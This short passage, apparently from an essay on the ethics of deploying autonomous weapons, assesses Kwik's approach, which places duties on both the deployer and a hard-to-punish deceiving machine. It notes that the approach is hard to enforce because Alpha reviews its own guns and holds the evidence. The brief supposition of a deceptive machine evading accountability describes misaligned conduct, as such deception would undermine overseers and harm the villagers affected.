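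Kwik's approach to war is the only one of the four that clearly places duties on both sides, which suits a setting where the deceiver is hard to punish and the deployer can switch the machine off. But it is hard to enforce, because Alpha reviews its own guns, decides when to withdraw them and holds most of the evidence about why they fired, and the villagers have no regulator to complain to.
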